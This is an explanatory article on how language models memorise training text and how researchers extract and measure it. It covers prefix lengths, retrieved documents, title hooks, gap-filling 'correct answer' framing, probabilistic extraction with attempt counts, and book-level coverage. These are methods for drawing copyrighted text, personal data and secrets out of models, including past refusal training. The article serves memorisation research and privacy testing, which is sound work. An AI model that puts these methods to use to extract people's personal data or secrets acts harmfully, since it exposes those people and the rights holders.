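# Priming phrases and memorised text: how next-token probabilities lead language models to reproduce protected data, and how to measure it

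## How language models continue text, and what safety training adds

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Its developers train it on an enormous collection of writing, adjusting its numerical parameters (the weights) until it predicts that writing well. The weights come to encode some passages, which may include parts of novels, news articles or somebody's personal details, so closely that the model can reproduce them word for word when given a suitable opening phrase. This happens even with models trained to decline to reproduce such text. How readily a model reproduces a passage depends on the probability it assigns to each small piece of text in turn.

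### Tokens and their probabilities

Language models split text into tokens, each a word or part of a word, from a fixed list called the vocabulary. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) is a suite of models built to study memorisation, with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Its design is adapted from Meta's Llama 3, which has a vocabulary of 128,000. Fifty tokens come to about 37 English words.

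Given any text, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and these next-token probabilities add up to one. Software then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Each run uses all the text so far, including the model's own output.

The probability of a whole passage follows by the chain rule: multiply the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given all the text before it. For a prompt *p* and a continuation of *n* tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, call the result the generation probability:

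P(*y* | *p*) = P(*y*₁ | *p*) × P(*y*₂ | *p*, *y*₁) × … × P(*y*ₙ | *p*, *y*₁ … *y*ₙ₋₁)

In this example, a tester gives a model the sentence "The lamplighter of Orrin Quay kept nine brass keys" up to "kept". The table compares a model whose training data lacked the sentence with one that has memorised it. The sentence and the probabilities are invented, and each word counts as one token.

| Text so far | Next token in the sentence | Its probability, sentence not in training data | That model's likeliest token | Its probability, sentence memorised |
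|---|---|---|---|---|
| … kept | nine | 0.02 | a (0.31) | 0.90 |
| … kept nine | brass | 0.01 | cats (0.12) | 0.95 |
| … kept nine brass | keys | 0.15 | lamps (0.22) | 0.98 |
| Product | | 0.00003 | | 0.84 |

The first model would produce the ending about three times in 100,000 attempts, and the second more than four times in five. Multiplication lowers the probability much further over longer passages. If each of fifty tokens has a probability of 0.9, the model will generate the whole passage about 0.5 per cent of the time, and even at 0.99 each, only about 60 per cent. A model that dependably reproduces fifty tokens of ordinary prose must be close to certain at nearly every step. Each token's probability depends on all the earlier text, so a lead-in (text placed before the point of continuation) can raise the first few probabilities, after which it is mostly the passage's own words that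 keep the later ones high.

### Turning probabilities into text

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so a given prompt has exactly one continuation. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so repeated runs of the same prompt can differ. Developers usually adjust how the token is drawn. A temperature below 1 concentrates probability on the most probable tokens, and a temperature above 1 spreads it out. Top-k sampling discards all but the k most probable tokens, so setting k = 1 is the same as greedy decoding. Many deployed chatbots sample, whereas most memorisation tests have used greedy decoding because it gives a single continuation for each prompt.

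Greedy decoding and sampling can give different results for the same passage. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, gave Pythia 12B, an openly released model, the first 50 tokens of a text from its training data. Greedy decoding reproduced the next 36 tokens, but the correct 37th token ranked second, so greedy decoding chose a different one and diverged from the original for the rest of the passage. With the correct token in place, every later token of the original ranked first. A greedy test would therefore have recorded the passage as not extractable, but sampling from the top 40 tokens produced the whole 50-token ending with a probability of 16.2 per cent, or about one attempt in six.

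### Why training to predict text stores some of it

During training, an algorithm compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually comes next and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. From most text, the model learns general patterns, such as grammar, common facts or the habits of a genre. But general knowledge isn't enough to predict that the lamplighter had nine brass keys. The model can predict those words well only by storing them, and doing so improves its score on the training objective just as learning general patterns does.

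A language model can memorise only a limited amount of text. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on random strings, which contain no general patterns to learn, and found that they stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold roughly 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues report about 7 terabytes of training text for one model of that size, which is about two thousand times as much. The estimate comes from models of at most 20 million parameters, so it is best read as an order of magnitude, but the gap is wide enough that a large model cannot have stored most of its training data verbatim.

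Memorisation begins early in training, alongside useful learning. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) tracked passages that Pythia-1B had memorised by the end of training. Within the first one per cent of training, the model already predicted these passages better than comparable ones. By step 10,000, greedy decoding got more than 80 per cent of their tokens right. The model's score on a test of basic grammar first levelled off at about the same time. The sample was small, with 32 passages per group, though the researchers report results for models of several sizes.

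Three causes account for much of which texts stick:

- **Repetition.** The more copies of a text the training data contain relative to their total size, the more firmly the model memorises it. Wei and colleagues established this by inserting passages between 0 and 256 times into collections of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens: the same number of copies left a weaker trace in the larger collection.
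- **Model size.** Larger models memorise more, and Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, found the growth to be log-linear, meaning that each tenfold increase in size adds a roughly equal amount.
- **Distinctive wording.** A text full of rare words gives a model little to predict from general knowledge, so more of what it learns about that text is specific to it.

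The evidence for the third is weaker than for the other two. Morris and colleagues removed all duplicates from a set of English web text, trained a 20-million-parameter model on it, and found that the documents with the rarest words were typically the most memorised. The most extreme cases were stray passages of Japanese, Chinese and Hebrew. *Memory Dial* (2026), which describes a training method with an adjustable pressure to memorise, seems to contradict this, because common sequences had higher probability than rare ones at every setting. I think the conflict comes mostly from differences in measurement.

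*Memory Dial* compares raw probabilities, which favour common wording even before a model has memorised anything. Morris and colleagues instead subtract what a reference model could predict anyway. Rare sequences also gained the most in *Memory Dial* as the pressure rose, which fits Morris and colleagues' finding.

Repetition is not strictly necessary either. Eichin and colleagues found that memorised passages occurring more than five times needed repeated exposure to survive, because training on other text kept overwriting them. Memorised passages occurring five times or fewer lay, on average, in directions that other training did not disturb. A model is unlikely to memorise a secret that appears only once in its training data, but a tester cannot assume that it hasn't.

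### What safety training adds

This first, long training produces a base model, which only continues text. Given a question, it may write an answer, or it may write more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. Developers turn it into an assistant with further training, called post-training, alignment or safety training.

The further training introduces a chat format, in which special markers show where the operator's instructions, the user's turn and the assistant's turn begin. The network still processes the conversation as a single sequence of tokens, and its reply continues that sequence. Developers then train the model on example conversations, and often on pairs of better and worse replies as well. In the safety training that *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) describes, only the assistant's tokens count towards the training objective, so the model learns to produce replies and not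 to imitate users. It learns to refuse in the same way, from examples that pair a request with a reply declining it. A refusal is therefore a continuation that training has made probable after certain requests. Experiments are needed to determine how far its effect extends past the first words of a reply.

Post-training takes far less data than the first training. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) gives the developers' figures for two open model families. Olmo 3 had 5.93 trillion tokens of first training and 45 billion tokens of post-training, which is under one per cent as much. SmolLM3 had 11.2 trillion tokens before post-training and 37.5 billion during it. Refusals make up only part of the post-training data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reuses the Olmo 3 recipe, lists 2.1 million example answers,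 10,957 of them from one safety set, CoCoNot.

The stages are not sharply separated, because some base models practise answering instructions before their safety training begins. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that its base model went through a middle stage of 100 billion tokens, about one per cent of which came from a set of instructions with answers.

The "superficial alignment hypothesis" holds that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge in pre-training, and that later training mainly teaches it which formats to use. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested a version of this by measuring how much extra information a pre-trained model needs to do a task well. For some tasks, a program of 151 kilobytes was enough. Critics cited in the paper reply that performance on many tasks keeps improving with much more training, which would be odd if the model already had the ability. The paper's experiments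 covered mathematics, translation and instruction-following, but did not measure memorised passages. The results make it plausible that safety training leaves such passages in the weights, but a direct test is needed to establish this.

### Memorisation, extraction and regurgitation

People often use these words interchangeably, which leads to disputes. In *The Files are in the Computer*, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) distinguish between them for a legal audience.

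A language model has memorised a specific training text when its weights encode that text, which shows as an unusually high probability for the text. This is true whether or not the model ever generates it. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) illustrates this with a quotation from *The Great Gatsby*, computing the probability that each of several Llama 1 models would continue the quotation exactly. The probability was highest for the 30-billion-parameter model.

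Extraction means deliberately getting a model to output memorised text. Carlini and colleagues did this by prompting models with 50 to 500 tokens from a training text (the prefix) and checking whether the models reproduced the next 50 tokens (the suffix) verbatim.

Regurgitation is any output that reproduces memorised text exactly or almost exactly, whether or not anyone sought it. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft over such output in December 2023. In one example from its complaint, GPT-4 continued the opening of an article about taxi medallions with long stretches of the original, with a few scattered changes. Cooper and Grimmelmann point out that it is unclear from the complaint whether the prompts were meant to produce copies. OpenAI suggested that the newspaper had either told the model to regurgitate or picked its examples from many attempts. If the prompts were meant to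 produce copies, the output is also extraction, but in either case the model had already memorised the text during training.

A model may have memorised a passage that no known prompt reliably elicits, so a failed extraction attempt does not show that the passage is absent from the weights.

The harm from reproducing memorised text depends on the kind of text. For copyrighted works, such as books and news articles, the concern is usually long passages, and a near-exact copy may matter as much as an exact one. For personal data, such as an email address or date of birth, and secrets, such as passwords and access keys, a few tokens can cause harm. A secret is useless if even one character is wrong. Hayes and colleagues add that an attacker can often check a card number or phone number by other means, so one correct answer among many wrong ones may be enough.

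### Text in the weights and text in the prompt

A model can also output protected text that it never memorised if the text is in its prompt. The simplest example is a request to repeat a passage supplied in the same message. Cooper and colleagues tested this on an OLMo 2 model with 3,000 passages from the training data and 3,000 from outside it. The model repeated both sets at equal rates, so its copying did not show whether it had memorised a passage.

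When a short opening leads a model to reproduce several hundred further words of an article, the prompt does not contain all the information in the output. Critics of extraction evidence sometimes argue that the prompt always does. The economist Tyler Cowen, mocking the *Times* complaint, wrote that one could find the newspaper's lead article on a toothpick, given precise enough instructions for measuring and translating it. In his example, the instructions do contain all the information. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) argues more generally that if a passage emerges only under certain prompts, the model's memory is unevenly accessible, but it does not follow that the prompt supplied the passage. A sound test has to rule out that the prompt did so.

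It is hard to tell whether a deployed chatbot is reproducing training data or copying from its prompt, because the user's message is only part of that prompt. The operator usually puts system instructions before the message, where the user can't see them. Many products also search the web or a company's files and add what they find to the prompt. A password in the system instructions can leak even if it was never in the training data, and a chatbot that prints a full news article may be copying a page it just fetched.

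An operator can stop a leak from the prompt by deleting the password from the system instructions or restricting which documents the search may reach. Text memorised in the weights stays there until someone changes the model to remove it, and until then the operator can only filter the output or train the model to refuse. A tester who cannot see the full prompt, or at least switch off the search, often cannot tell from the output alone whether the leaked text came from the prompt or the weights.

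## Choosing the lead-in: priming phrases and "correct answer" framing

A lead-in works because it is evidence about which text the model is continuing. Without a lead-in, the model could produce any of a huge number of documents, so each one is very improbable. When a phrase opens one document and almost no others, that document's next words become the most likely continuation.

### How an opening phrase singles out a text

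In this invented example, one in every million texts that a model might have to continue is a story about the lamplighter of Orrin Quay. If the text is that story, it opens with the words "The lamplighter of Orrin Quay" with probability 0.9, since a few copies begin with a title page instead. If the text is anything else, the probability of that opening is one in a billion. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the text is the story once those words have appeared:

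P(story | phrase) = (10⁻⁶ × 0.9) ÷ (10⁻⁶ × 0.9 + (1 − 10⁻⁶) × 10⁻⁹) ≈ 0.999

The five words raise the story's probability from one in a million to near certainty because they are 900 million times as probable in the story as anywhere else. A stock opening raises it much less. If the story began "Once upon a time" with the same probability of 0.9, and one in every thousand other texts did too, the story's probability would rise to only about one in 1,100. For the same reason, a document's most famous line can be a poor lead-in, because other writers quote it and then continue in their own words.

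The probability of the next word depends on more than identifying the story:

P(next word | lead-in) = P(story | lead-in) × P(next word | story, lead-in) + the contributions of all other texts

A lead-in acts mainly on the first factor. Training has largely settled the second, how well the model can recite the right story once it has found it. *OWL* (Srivastava, Korukluoglu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on passages from 20 novels and found a wide gap between recognising a book and recalling its words. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, named the title and author for 92.3 per cent of the English passages. With a character's name hidden in the same passages, GPT-4o supplied the right name only 38.6 per cent of the time. Hiding the name also removes a clue to the book, so the comparison somewhat overstates the gap.

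This arithmetic is a way of reasoning about a language model's behaviour. It doesn't describe the machinery, because a model keeps no list of documents with a prior probability beside each. Two papers give this reasoning theoretical support. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) assumes that every training document comes from a hidden "concept", such as the pattern of a Wikipedia biography, which goes from name to nationality to occupation. To predict such documents well, a model has to infer the concept from the words so far. *Beyond the Black Box* (2024) likewise treats the prompt as new evidence, which updates a stored distribution into the one for the next token. It argues only that text generation is consistent with Bayesian learning, not that networks carry out the calculation.

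### Exact prefixes and their length

An exact prefix is usually the strongest evidence a tester can give a model about which document to continue. Each additional token that fits that document and little else shifts the odds further towards it. Carlini and colleagues found in 2022 that longer prefixes let them extract a larger share of training texts. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* shows that the extractable share of individual books also rises with prefix length, then begins to level off, because most books contain passages that the model never memorised. The share stayed at zero at every prefix length for *Great Big Beautiful Life*, a novel outside the training data.

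In *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on ordinary web text. They drew 50,000 random passages from the web-crawl portion of the Pile, a public training collection, and computed the probability that a model would generate 32 tokens of each passage after prefixes of 32, 64 and 128 tokens. For Llama 3 8B, the number of extractable passages rose from 116 with the shortest prefix to 659 with the longest. For Falcon 7B, it rose from 44 to 571. The highest count is only about 1.3 per cent of the sample.

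This study defines "extractable" broadly, counting any passage whose generation probability exceeds e⁻¹⁶ (about one in nine million, or an average of 0.61 per token). Satvaty and colleagues chose this threshold for an attacker who can make between one and ten million attempts, and to include borderline passages. A tester limited to a hundred queries would find far fewer passages.

Testing with an exact prefix can lead to an overestimate of memorisation when the suffix is predictable from the prefix. In one of the study's examples, the prefix is the start of a PDF file, with internal objects numbered 1 to 7, and the suffix continues the numbering to 11. In another, a forum post repeats itself, so the prefix already contains the whole suffix. A model could continue either without having memorised it, and a longer prefix makes such patterns more obvious. The researchers scored no unseen text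 for comparison, so their counts include an unknown number of these cases.

Testing with a long prefix can also overstate the risk that a stranger could extract the data. A 128-token prefix is about 95 words of the exact text. Anyone can copy that much from a book's free preview, but someone trying to extract a password does not have the words that precede it.

### Text placed before the prefix

Products often put retrieved documents before the user's words in the prompt, so Satvaty and colleagues scored every passage three times: with the prefix alone, with the prefix after the most closely related document in a collection of 67,655, and with the prefix after the least related one. The documents came from Wikipedia, PubMed and the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites. The table gives the number of extractable passages in each condition. The overlap is the number of passages extractable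 both with the prefix alone and after the related document, divided by the number extractable in at least one of those two conditions.

| Model | Prefix length (tokens) | Prefix alone | After related document | After unrelated document | Overlap, alone and related |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 116 | 95 | 106 | 0.715 |
| | 64 | 384 | 387 | 384 | 0.880 |
| | 128 | 659 | 672 | 665 | 0.912 |
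| OLMo 2 7B | 32 | 87 | 74 | 80 | 0.677 |
| | 64 | 325 | 317 | 319 | 0.840 |
| | 128 | 582 | 592 | 580 | 0.912 |
| Falcon 7B | 32 | 44 | 44 | 44 | 0.725 |
| | 64 | 285 | 279 | 275 | 0.905 |
| | 128 | 571 | 567 | 568 | 0.952 |

The number of extractable passages can stay similar even when the passages themselves change. Going by the Llama figures for 32-token prefixes, 88 passages were extractable both alone and after a related document, 28 only alone, and 7 only after the document. With 128 tokens, 635 were extractable in both conditions, 24 only alone, and 37 only after the document. Satvaty and colleagues describe a core of passages that stay extractable whatever precedes them, and a boundary of passages whose extractability depends on the preceding text. The core grows with prefix length, as the Bayesian account would predict, because other evidence can change little once the prefix has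 identified the text almost for certain.

The researchers also conclude that added documents suppress extraction more often than they enable it. Their totals support this at 32 tokens for Llama and OLMo. But at 128 tokens the net effect is close to zero, and for both models slightly more passages are extractable after a related document than without one.

Most flips happen to passages that were already near the threshold. One that crossed it is from Keats's "Ode on a Grecian Urn", which is in the public domain. Prompted with the first two lines and part of the third, Llama gave the next 32 tokens a probability of about one in 1.7 billion. With a retrieved document in front of the prompt, the probability rose to about one in 6,700. The document begins with a discussion of possible words for a lover of silence and continues into an old letter. The part printed in the paper contains none of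 the poem. Perhaps the document's literary register made verse a more likely continuation.

A related document can also lower the probability of a continuation. OLMo's probability for the continuation of a government release on personal income fell from about one in 2,100 to one in a billion when an article about Alaska's income tax preceded the passage. A related document may supply competing continuations. Among Llama passages at or near the threshold with a 32-token prefix, a related document gave a lower probability than an unrelated one in 70 per cent of cases. With a 128-token prefix, the figure was 57.5 per cent and the typical difference was tiny.

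A test of bare prefixes will therefore miss some passages that a product could reproduce and include some that it could not. Testers should score the same passages in both settings and compare them one by one, because these differences can offset each other in the totals. The chat format needs its own test because it lowered the measured probabilities far more than any retrieved document did.

### Titles, requests and formats

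A tester who does not want to supply the text can name it instead. Janicki, Kanoulas and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, call a title used this way a "hook", because it narrows the model's likely answers. A title makes text from the work more likely but does little to determine which passage comes next, so it suits requests for a first page better than requests for something in the middle. It also reveals the subject, which was enough to pick out an unrelated passage when Janicki and colleagues gave models a title and three snippets (an original passage, a paraphrase and an unrelated passage) and had them rate how likely each was to belong to the document. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked the snippets correctly for 74.2 per cent of scientific papers it had probably seen and 76.0 per cent of papers too recent for it to have seen.

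Testers can also reverse the question and ask which book a passage comes from. This measures whether a model recognises the book, which it can do from very little. Srivastava and colleagues machine-translated passages from novels into six languages in which they could find no published translation. GPT-4o still named the title and author 69.4 per cent of the time, although it cannot have memorised that wording. Much of the recognition depends on characters' names. Across all the models tested, hiding the names in the English passages cut the average score from 63.8 to 33.6 per cent.

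A model told to complete a passage will probably continue it, but it can do so by writing something new in the same style. In *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models*, Ravichander, Fisher and colleagues (2025) tried this kind of request on excerpts from popular books and from books published after the models' training. For fiction, they gave the first 50 words and asked for more than 150 further words. For news articles, they added an instruction to complete the text exactly. The models rarely produced the original wording, so the researchers had to score partial overlap. Of the fiction excerpts that the test flagged as memorised by GPT-4, 56.8 per cent came from the popular books (the test's precision). Random guessing would have achieved about 50 per cent.

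GPT-4 may have memorised a lot despite its low score. By May 2024 it no longer reproduced the articles in the *New York Times* complaint word for word, which the researchers put down to further training or an output filter. Asking a model to continue a text tests both whether it has memorised the text and whether it will copy it, so a failure could be due to either.

A well-chosen request can also outperform the exact prefix. Kassem, Mahmoud and colleagues, in *Alpaca against Vicuna*, used one model to write and refine questions that would lead another to output a given training text. Their questions produced 23.7 per cent more overlap with the training text than the exact prefix did in the same instruction-trained models. To stop the questions from simply containing the text, they scored each one by

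α × overlap(output, suffix) − (1 − α) × overlap(question, suffix)

where α sets how much weight the output gets against the penalty for copying the suffix into the question.

The result undermines the common assumption that the exact prefix gives an upper bound on what a model will reproduce, but it is weaker as evidence of verbatim copying. For code from GitHub, the overlap score of the Alpaca 7B and 13B models rose from 0.270 to 0.322, where 1 is a perfect copy. The method also sampled 24 candidate questions in each of three rounds and kept the best, but tried the prefix only once. The penalty catches wording that a question shares with the passage but not shared content, and a model that had been given the passage wrote the first version of each question.

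The last ordinary lead-in is a surrounding format, such as a table, a form or a series of similar entries. IBM's *Prompt priming risk for AI*, an entry in the company's catalogue of AI risks, gives an example in which including personal information in a prompt makes similar kinds of personal information more likely in the output. Three staff entries with telephone numbers make a fourth such entry probable, but the model may just as well invent the number as recall it. A format helps to bring out a memorised record only if something else in the prompt, such as a name, points to that record.

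### "Correct answer" framing

No published work seems to use "correct answer tactic" as a fixed term. The nearest established term is IBM's "prompt priming", which covers any input that makes similar output more likely. "Correct answer" framing is narrower, and presents the wanted text as the one right answer to a question, quiz or gap. It imitates quiz books and answer keys, where each question is followed by a definite and usually correct answer, so it probably makes a short, definite answer more likely than a digression or an admission of ignorance. It cannot make the answer accurate if the model doesn't have the information.

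Researchers have used questions of this type for several years to find out which books a model has memorised. In *Speak, Memory* (2023), Chang, Cramer and colleagues took passages of 40 to 60 tokens containing a single proper name and asked the model to fill in the hidden name. They chose names because a reader can rarely work them out from the surrounding sentences. DE-COP (Duarte and colleagues, 2024) is a multiple-choice test in which the model has to pick the original passage from a set that includes three paraphrases of it, so random guessing succeeds a quarter of the time.

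Gap-filling can work well on famous novels. In Srivastava and colleagues' version, the share of names supplied correctly rose with model size, from 8.5 per cent for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to 33.1 per cent for the 405-billion-parameter one. Accuracy was close to zero on books published in 2024, which the models had probably not seen. This contrast is good evidence that the correct names came from memory.

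The results differ for less famous texts. Janicki and colleagues ran both tests, along with a plain request to continue the text, on about 100 excerpts from scientific papers of late 2020 and about 100 from papers of November 2024 onwards. They assumed that the models had trained on the older papers, and they knew that the newer ones were too recent to be in the training data. The table gives the share of excerpts that each test counted as memorised.

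| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, older papers | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, newer papers | GPT-4o, older papers | GPT-4o, newer papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice (DE-COP) | 91.8% | 82.3% | 74.5% | 68.8% |
| Filling in one name | 64.3% | 60.4% | 61.2% | 50.0% |
| Continuing the passage | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The request to continue can miss memorised text, and the "correct answer" tests can give false positives. Under the request to continue, an output counted as memorised if it matched at least 20 of about 37 tokens in order, and no output from either model did. The "correct answer" tests gave many positive results, but nearly as many for papers that the models could not have seen. A tester who ran the multiple-choice test only on the older papers would have reported 92 per cent memorisation for Claude, a large overestimate. The results do not rule out that the models had memorised some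 of the older papers. The models are only assumed to have been trained on any particular paper, and a single paper has far fewer copies in the training data than a bestseller.

Two faults in the framing account for much of this. First, the question may contain the answer. A multiple-choice question always does, and the model needs only some way to tell the author's prose from a paraphrase. Janicki and colleagues had another language model write the paraphrases, which may have left recognisable traces. In a gap-filling test, the surrounding words can give the answer away. If a tester hides "keys" in the sentence "The lamplighter of Orrin Quay kept nine brass keys on a ring, one for every door", anyone could fill the gap. If the tester hides "nine" instead, a model would have to know the sentence or make a lucky guess.

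The second fault is that a model pressed for one right answer may invent an answer. The gap-filling prompt used by Janicki and colleagues requires the model to guess. In Srivastava and colleagues' own gap-filling test, 93 per cent of the errors were wrong names and only 0.1 per cent were abstentions. When the models had to identify the book instead, 39 per cent of the errors were abstentions. The invented names can look convincing, since some belonged to other characters in the same book and some matched the language of the passage.

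Some guesses will also be right by chance. Srivastava and colleagues note that common names such as Alice were over-represented in the earlier test by Chang and colleagues, which made a high score easier to get. They balanced the names in their own test. A score from this type of test has little meaning without the score on matched controls, which shows how often the model answers correctly without having seen the text.

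Ravichander and colleagues tried to remove the first fault by hiding words that are hard to predict from their surroundings, which they found using BERT, a small older language model. They hid these words one at a time and asked the tested model to restore each one. An excerpt counted as memorised if the model restored at least two, so a single lucky guess was not enough. For GPT-4 on fiction, precision was about 82 per cent, compared with 56.8 per cent for the continuation test, whether the hidden words were characters' names or words chosen by BERT. At that precision, almost one flagged excerpt in five still came from a book that GPT-4 had not seen.

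The method did less well outside fiction. On a hundred articles from the *New York Times* complaint and a hundred newer CNN articles, its best precision for GPT-4 without further filtering was 64.7 per cent. The researchers then gave the same gaps to two weaker chat models and discarded every word those models could guess. Precision rose to 70 per cent, but the test then caught only 14 of the hundred *Times* articles. For GPT-3.5, a plain request to continue was more precise than any of the gap-filling variants. These figures are less reliable than those for fiction because the seen and unseen articles came from different outlets, and one outlet's missing words may have been easier to guess.

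None of these studies gave a model the same passage with and without the "correct answer" framing and compared how much of the original text it reproduced. They show how to interpret the model's answers, but whether the framing makes a model reproduce more memorised text than a plain prefix does remains untested.

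## Measuring how likely a model is to reproduce a text

A tester who can read a model's next-token probabilities can measure the effect of any lead-in by computing a passage's probability with and without it. Developers can do this for their own models, and outsiders can do it for open-weight models, whose weights are published. Most chatbots sold as a service don't show users these probabilities, so outsiders need other methods to test them. Even when the probabilities are available, most published memorisation figures come from a simpler test that doesn't use them.

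### The standard test

The tester takes 100 consecutive tokens from a text in the training data, gives the model the first 50, generates 50 more by greedy decoding, and checks whether they match the original exactly. Researchers call a match "discoverable extraction", and the extraction rate is the share of tested passages that match. Hayes and colleagues note that developers, including Google for Gemini and Meta for Llama, routinely report such rates when they release a model. The lengths are a convention, and Pythia's developers used 32 tokens for each part. The test suits models that simply continue text, because a chat model may reply to the opening tokens instead of continuing them.

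The test takes little compute and is easy to repeat, but a single result can mislead, whether it is a "yes" or a "no". In the Pythia 12B example described earlier, the result was "no" because the model ranked just one token of the passage second, although sampling would have produced the passage about once in six attempts.

The test can also make the opposite error. Suppose each of the 50 tokens in the passage is the most likely next token, with a probability of 0.6. Greedy decoding reproduces the passage every time, so the test result is "yes", but a chatbot that samples from the same probabilities would produce it about once in 120 billion attempts.

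### Turning a probability into a number of attempts

Hayes and colleagues replace the yes or no with the generation probability of the true suffix, a method known as probabilistic extraction. The tester feeds the whole passage, prefix and suffix together, through the model in one pass. At each position in the suffix, the model computes probabilities for the next token, and the tester reads off the one for the token that actually comes next. The model always has the true text before it, whatever it would have chosen itself, so there is no need to generate anything. This is called teacher forcing. Multiplying the 50 probabilities gives *p*, the chance of producing the suffix in one attempt. (Software adds their logarithms instead, because the product of many small numbers can become too small to store accurately.)

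The chance that one attempt fails is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Therefore:

P(at least one success in *n* attempts) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For a desired chance of success *q*, the number of attempts needed is:

*n* ≥ log(1 − *q*) ÷ log(1 − *p*)

The table applies these formulas to a 50-token suffix.

| Average probability per token | Probability of the whole suffix | Attempts for a 50% chance | Attempts for a 95% chance |
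|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 8 × 10¹⁴ | 3 × 10¹⁵ |
| 0.80 | 0.000014 | about 49,000 | about 210,000 |
| 0.90 | 0.005 | 135 | 580 |
| 0.95 | 0.077 | 9 | 38 |
| 0.99 | 0.605 | 1 | 4 |

If the tokens in a 50-token suffix have an average probability of 0.5, a thousand attempts per second would take more than 100,000 years to reach a 95 per cent chance of reproducing the suffix at least once. At an average of 0.99, four attempts are enough. This average is the geometric mean, the value that would give the same product if every token had it. One surprising word can make the whole suffix much less likely. If 49 tokens have a probability of 0.99 and the other has 0.001, the suffix's probability falls from about 60 per cent to 0.06 per cent. Longer suffixes are also less likely at the same average. At an average of 0.9, a suffix of 100 tokens has a probability of only 0.0027 per cent, so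 testers should compare probabilities only for suffixes of the same length.

To check the formula, Hayes and colleagues generated 1,000 continuations for each of 250 Wikipedia passages with Pythia 6.9B. The true suffixes appeared at the rate predicted from a single pass.

They deliberately do not recommend values for *n* and *q*, because the acceptable risk depends on the text. A developer might tolerate a stock phrase that appears after a few attempts, but not somebody's telephone number. One option is to set *n* to the largest number of queries that an attacker could afford or that the operator allows. However, a limit on each user does not cap the total number of queries across all users. If a million users each try once, a passage with a probability of one in 100,000 will appear about ten times.

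The choice of *n* and *q* can change a test's result considerably. Hayes and colleagues scored 10,000 emails from the Enron collection, which is part of the Pile. The greedy test extracted 1.3 per cent of them from Pythia 2.8B, while the probabilistic rate reached 9.04 per cent with unlimited attempts. For Pythia 12B, the figures were 3.07 and 16.07 per cent. With few attempts, the greedy test gave the higher rate. For Pythia 2.8B, the probabilistic rate took more than 17 attempts to reach the greedy rate when it counted only emails with at least a 50 per cent chance of appearing, and more than 169 when the required chance was 99.9 per cent.

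The greedy test can also rank models in the wrong order, making the riskier one look safer. It extracted more emails from Pythia 1B than from GPT-Neo 1.3B, a model of similar size that was also trained on the Pile. With sampling, GPT-Neo had the higher extraction rate at every number of attempts.

### Choosing the decoding rule

The probability of generating a passage depends on the decoding rule. Under greedy decoding, it is always 0 or 1. Sampling from the full vocabulary gives every passage a probability above 0. Most of the work described here uses top-k sampling with k = 40 and a temperature of 1, which keeps the 40 most likely tokens at each step and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1.

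Under this rule, rescaling raises the probability of every token that remains. If the top 40 tokens together have 98 per cent of the probability at each step, rescaling makes a 50-token suffix about 2.7 times as likely. But if even one token of the suffix ranks 41st or lower, the whole suffix has zero probability and can never be produced. The rates of 9.04 and 16.07 per cent for unlimited attempts are therefore upper limits. They count every email whose probability is above zero, including any that would take too many attempts to produce in practice.

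Carlini and colleagues preferred greedy decoding because random sampling favours novel text, which hinders extraction. That is a good reason if the tester makes only one attempt, but Hayes and colleagues reply that real users can make many, often with a model that samples. Someone testing a product should use that product's own settings. The top-40 rule is more useful for comparing models, since several studies have already used it.

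Temperature also needs to be reported. Lowering it makes a passage more likely if every token is the model's first choice. The Pythia 12B passage would eventually become less likely, because the probability of its one second-ranked token falls toward zero as the temperature approaches zero and sampling becomes greedy decoding.

### Measuring a whole book

Extraction rates usually come from passages picked at random from a large collection, so they are a poor guide to any particular book, which is what its author or publisher cares about. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* introduces a sliding window to test a single book. Starting at the beginning of the book, the tester takes 100 tokens, computes the probability of the second 50 given the first 50, moves forward ten characters and repeats. *The Great Gatsby* has 270,870 characters, so it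 yields about 27,000 windows.

The windows overlap because outsiders rarely know how a developer divided a book into training sequences, and a passage's score may be high from one starting point and low from another. Measuring positions in characters also lets researchers compare models that tokenise the text differently.

The result is the extraction coverage, the share of the book that lies inside at least one suffix whose probability reaches a threshold τ:

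coverage(τ) = characters inside at least one suffix with *p* ≥ τ ÷ all characters in the book

For example, suppose a text has 1,000 characters and two suffixes reach the threshold, one spanning characters 201 to 420 and the other 351 to 560. Together they span 360 different characters, so the coverage is 36 per cent.

Fifty tokens are roughly 200 characters, so each character falls within about 20 suffixes. Coverage is a generous measure because it counts a character if just one of those suffixes reaches the threshold.

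The study's main threshold is a probability of 0.1 per cent, equivalent to an average of about 0.87 per token. At that probability, a 95 per cent chance of success takes about 3,000 attempts. A stricter threshold shows how much of a book is easy to extract. At a threshold of 25 per cent, coverage was 54.39 per cent for George Orwell's *1984* and Llama 3.1 70B. The model would need four attempts or fewer, on average, to produce each suffix that met this threshold.

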